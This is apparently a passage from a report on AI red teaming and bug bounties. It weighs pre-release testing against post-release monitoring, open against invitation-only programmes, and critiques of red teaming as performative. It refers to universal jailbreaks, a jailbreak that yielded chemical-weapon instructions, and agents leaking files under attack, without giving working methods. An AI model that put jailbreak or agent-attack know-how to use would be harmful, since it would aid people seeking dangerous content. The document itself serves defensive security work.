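If testers find a flaw before release, no member of the public has had a chance to exploit it. After release, testers compete with malicious users to find flaws first. Suppose invited testers spend 100 hours a week on a product, malicious users of equal skill spend 300, and every hour has the same chance of success. The testers will find a given flaw first a quarter of the time. If they doubled their hours, malicious users would still find it first 60% of the time.

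The drawback of early testing is that the system keeps changing afterwards. If a developer updates a product five times in a year, and each update has a 10% chance of reopening a weakness, the chance that at least one does is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Replaying old attacks after each update is an inexpensive way to catch reopened weaknesses, but it cannot reveal new kinds of attack. Majumdar and colleagues argue that users and threats change too, so developers need to keep monitoring the systems they have tested.

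Monitoring shows what people do with a product, including failures that nobody intended. It shows nothing about attacks that no user has tried, and little about attacks it fails to recognise. Participants in a challenge can find untried attacks, but their results do not show how many users would attempt them.

British officials have supported bounties as a way to keep safeguards effective after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. According to Professional Security, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have also drawn up principles for such programmes, using AISI's experience of judging Gray Swan's agent contest.

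Barton-Cooper and Gleave want reporting to stay open all year, and criticise rounds that last a month or two and cover a single product. When a developer has no programme for jailbreaks, reports can go without a proper response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

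Short rounds, however, focus attention on a system while the developer can still delay its release, and they make it easier to count the hours of work behind a result. Standing programmes for ordinary software tend to lose researchers' attention as they age. Holding a round before each major release and keeping a reporting channel open between rounds would provide most of the benefits of both short rounds and standing programmes. Anthropic's programme already comes close to this for the people it admits.

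### Whether red teaming is for show

Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks what testers find, decides what to fix and checks the repairs. Feffer and colleagues had raised a similar concern in a 2024 review subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", which found little agreement on how to structure red teaming.

Invitation-only challenges are especially open to this criticism, because one company can choose the testers, the target and the grader, then decide whether to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers who boast about surviving outside tests have a reason to understate what testers find. Gleave's organisation does such testing for developers, so he knows the process first-hand and also stands to gain from more of it.

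A related criticism is that organisers test a model apart from its use. For example, a hospital assistant that drafts notes for patients' records might resist every attack in a challenge, while busy nurses approve its drafts without reading them. An error would then reach a patient with no attacker involved. Majumdar and colleagues recommend examining a system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. They would ask at the start whether the problem needs AI at all, which people invited to attack a finished product are too late to do.

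Defenders of these exercises can point out that a report at DEF CON led to changes in OLMo's documentation, a tester exposed a fault in the software around Anthropic's classifier, and OpenAI changed its products after reports from AISI. These examples show that the exercises were more than a performance, although companies and organisers have more reason to publicise findings they acted on than findings they ignored.

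Kennedy and colleagues instead propose changing who takes part. They accept that in-house testers may know too much about the system, share similar backgrounds and rely on the developer's own categories of harm. Public exercises with a government partner bring in people who would describe the harms differently, and can help small firms that have no red team. But a public partner does not guarantee openness, since the results of the exercise at CAMLIS remain unpublished.

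Testing a model alone is also more defensible than the critics suggest, as long as it isn't the only test. If an agent in a finished product leaks a file, repeating the attack on the bare model helps engineers tell whether the model or the surrounding software failed. Gray Swan's contests showed that an attack on one model often works on others, which a test of a single finished product would not reveal. Neither kind of test would catch the nurses, because that requires watching ordinary people use the system, as NIST did in part of its pilot.

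The testers' skill makes no difference if no result could change a decision. An outsider can therefore often tell whether a challenge is for show by asking what the organiser committed to beforehand. A serious organiser can write down which results would delay the release, who will repair the flaws and which figures it will publish whatever happens.

### Which format suits which purpose

Before releasing a system that might help someone build a biological weapon, a developer should have a small, vetted group test it, because the questions and answers are too dangerous to circulate. The group needs a separate copy of the complete system, permission to use scripts, and feedback on what the grader accepts. Contracted experts, who are paid even if they find nothing, should do most of the testing, and the developer can offer a bounty at the same time to attract people it doesn't know.

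Experts shouldn't spend their time on things a developer can check for itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A developer can automate much of that search and invite experts once the search stops producing anything new.

An open bounty with safe harbour is usually the better way to find flaws that expose other people's files, because reviewers can verify such flaws easily and a large crowd will try more routes through a large product. An invited live event makes sense when the company wants concentrated attention on a new feature or has too few staff to read reports from the public.

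Open competitions suit attacks on agents if the organiser can simulate the agent's surroundings. Nobody is harmed when a simulated clerk reveals an invented patient's records, so the organiser has little reason to restrict entry. Open competitions also produce many successful attacks, which can be reused in automated tests. An organiser who wants variety should pay for the first success of each kind rather than for every success.

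Testing for cultural bias requires people who know the culture, whether or not they have attacked a model before. They should help to write the scope, and each language needs several annotators. A fixed set of automated tests can compare successive versions of a product more cheaply and consistently than any group of people, as long as someone keeps adding new attacks.

A small company that builds an application on another firm's model can't retrain the model, and it may assume that the model's developer has already tested everything that matters. The faults it can repair are mostly in its own software, such as letting the assistant open files it shouldn't or send them to the wrong place. A private bounty with a dozen experienced researchers would cover those faults without producing more reports than a few engineers could read. The company could open the bounty to everyone once the invited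 researchers had stopped finding much.
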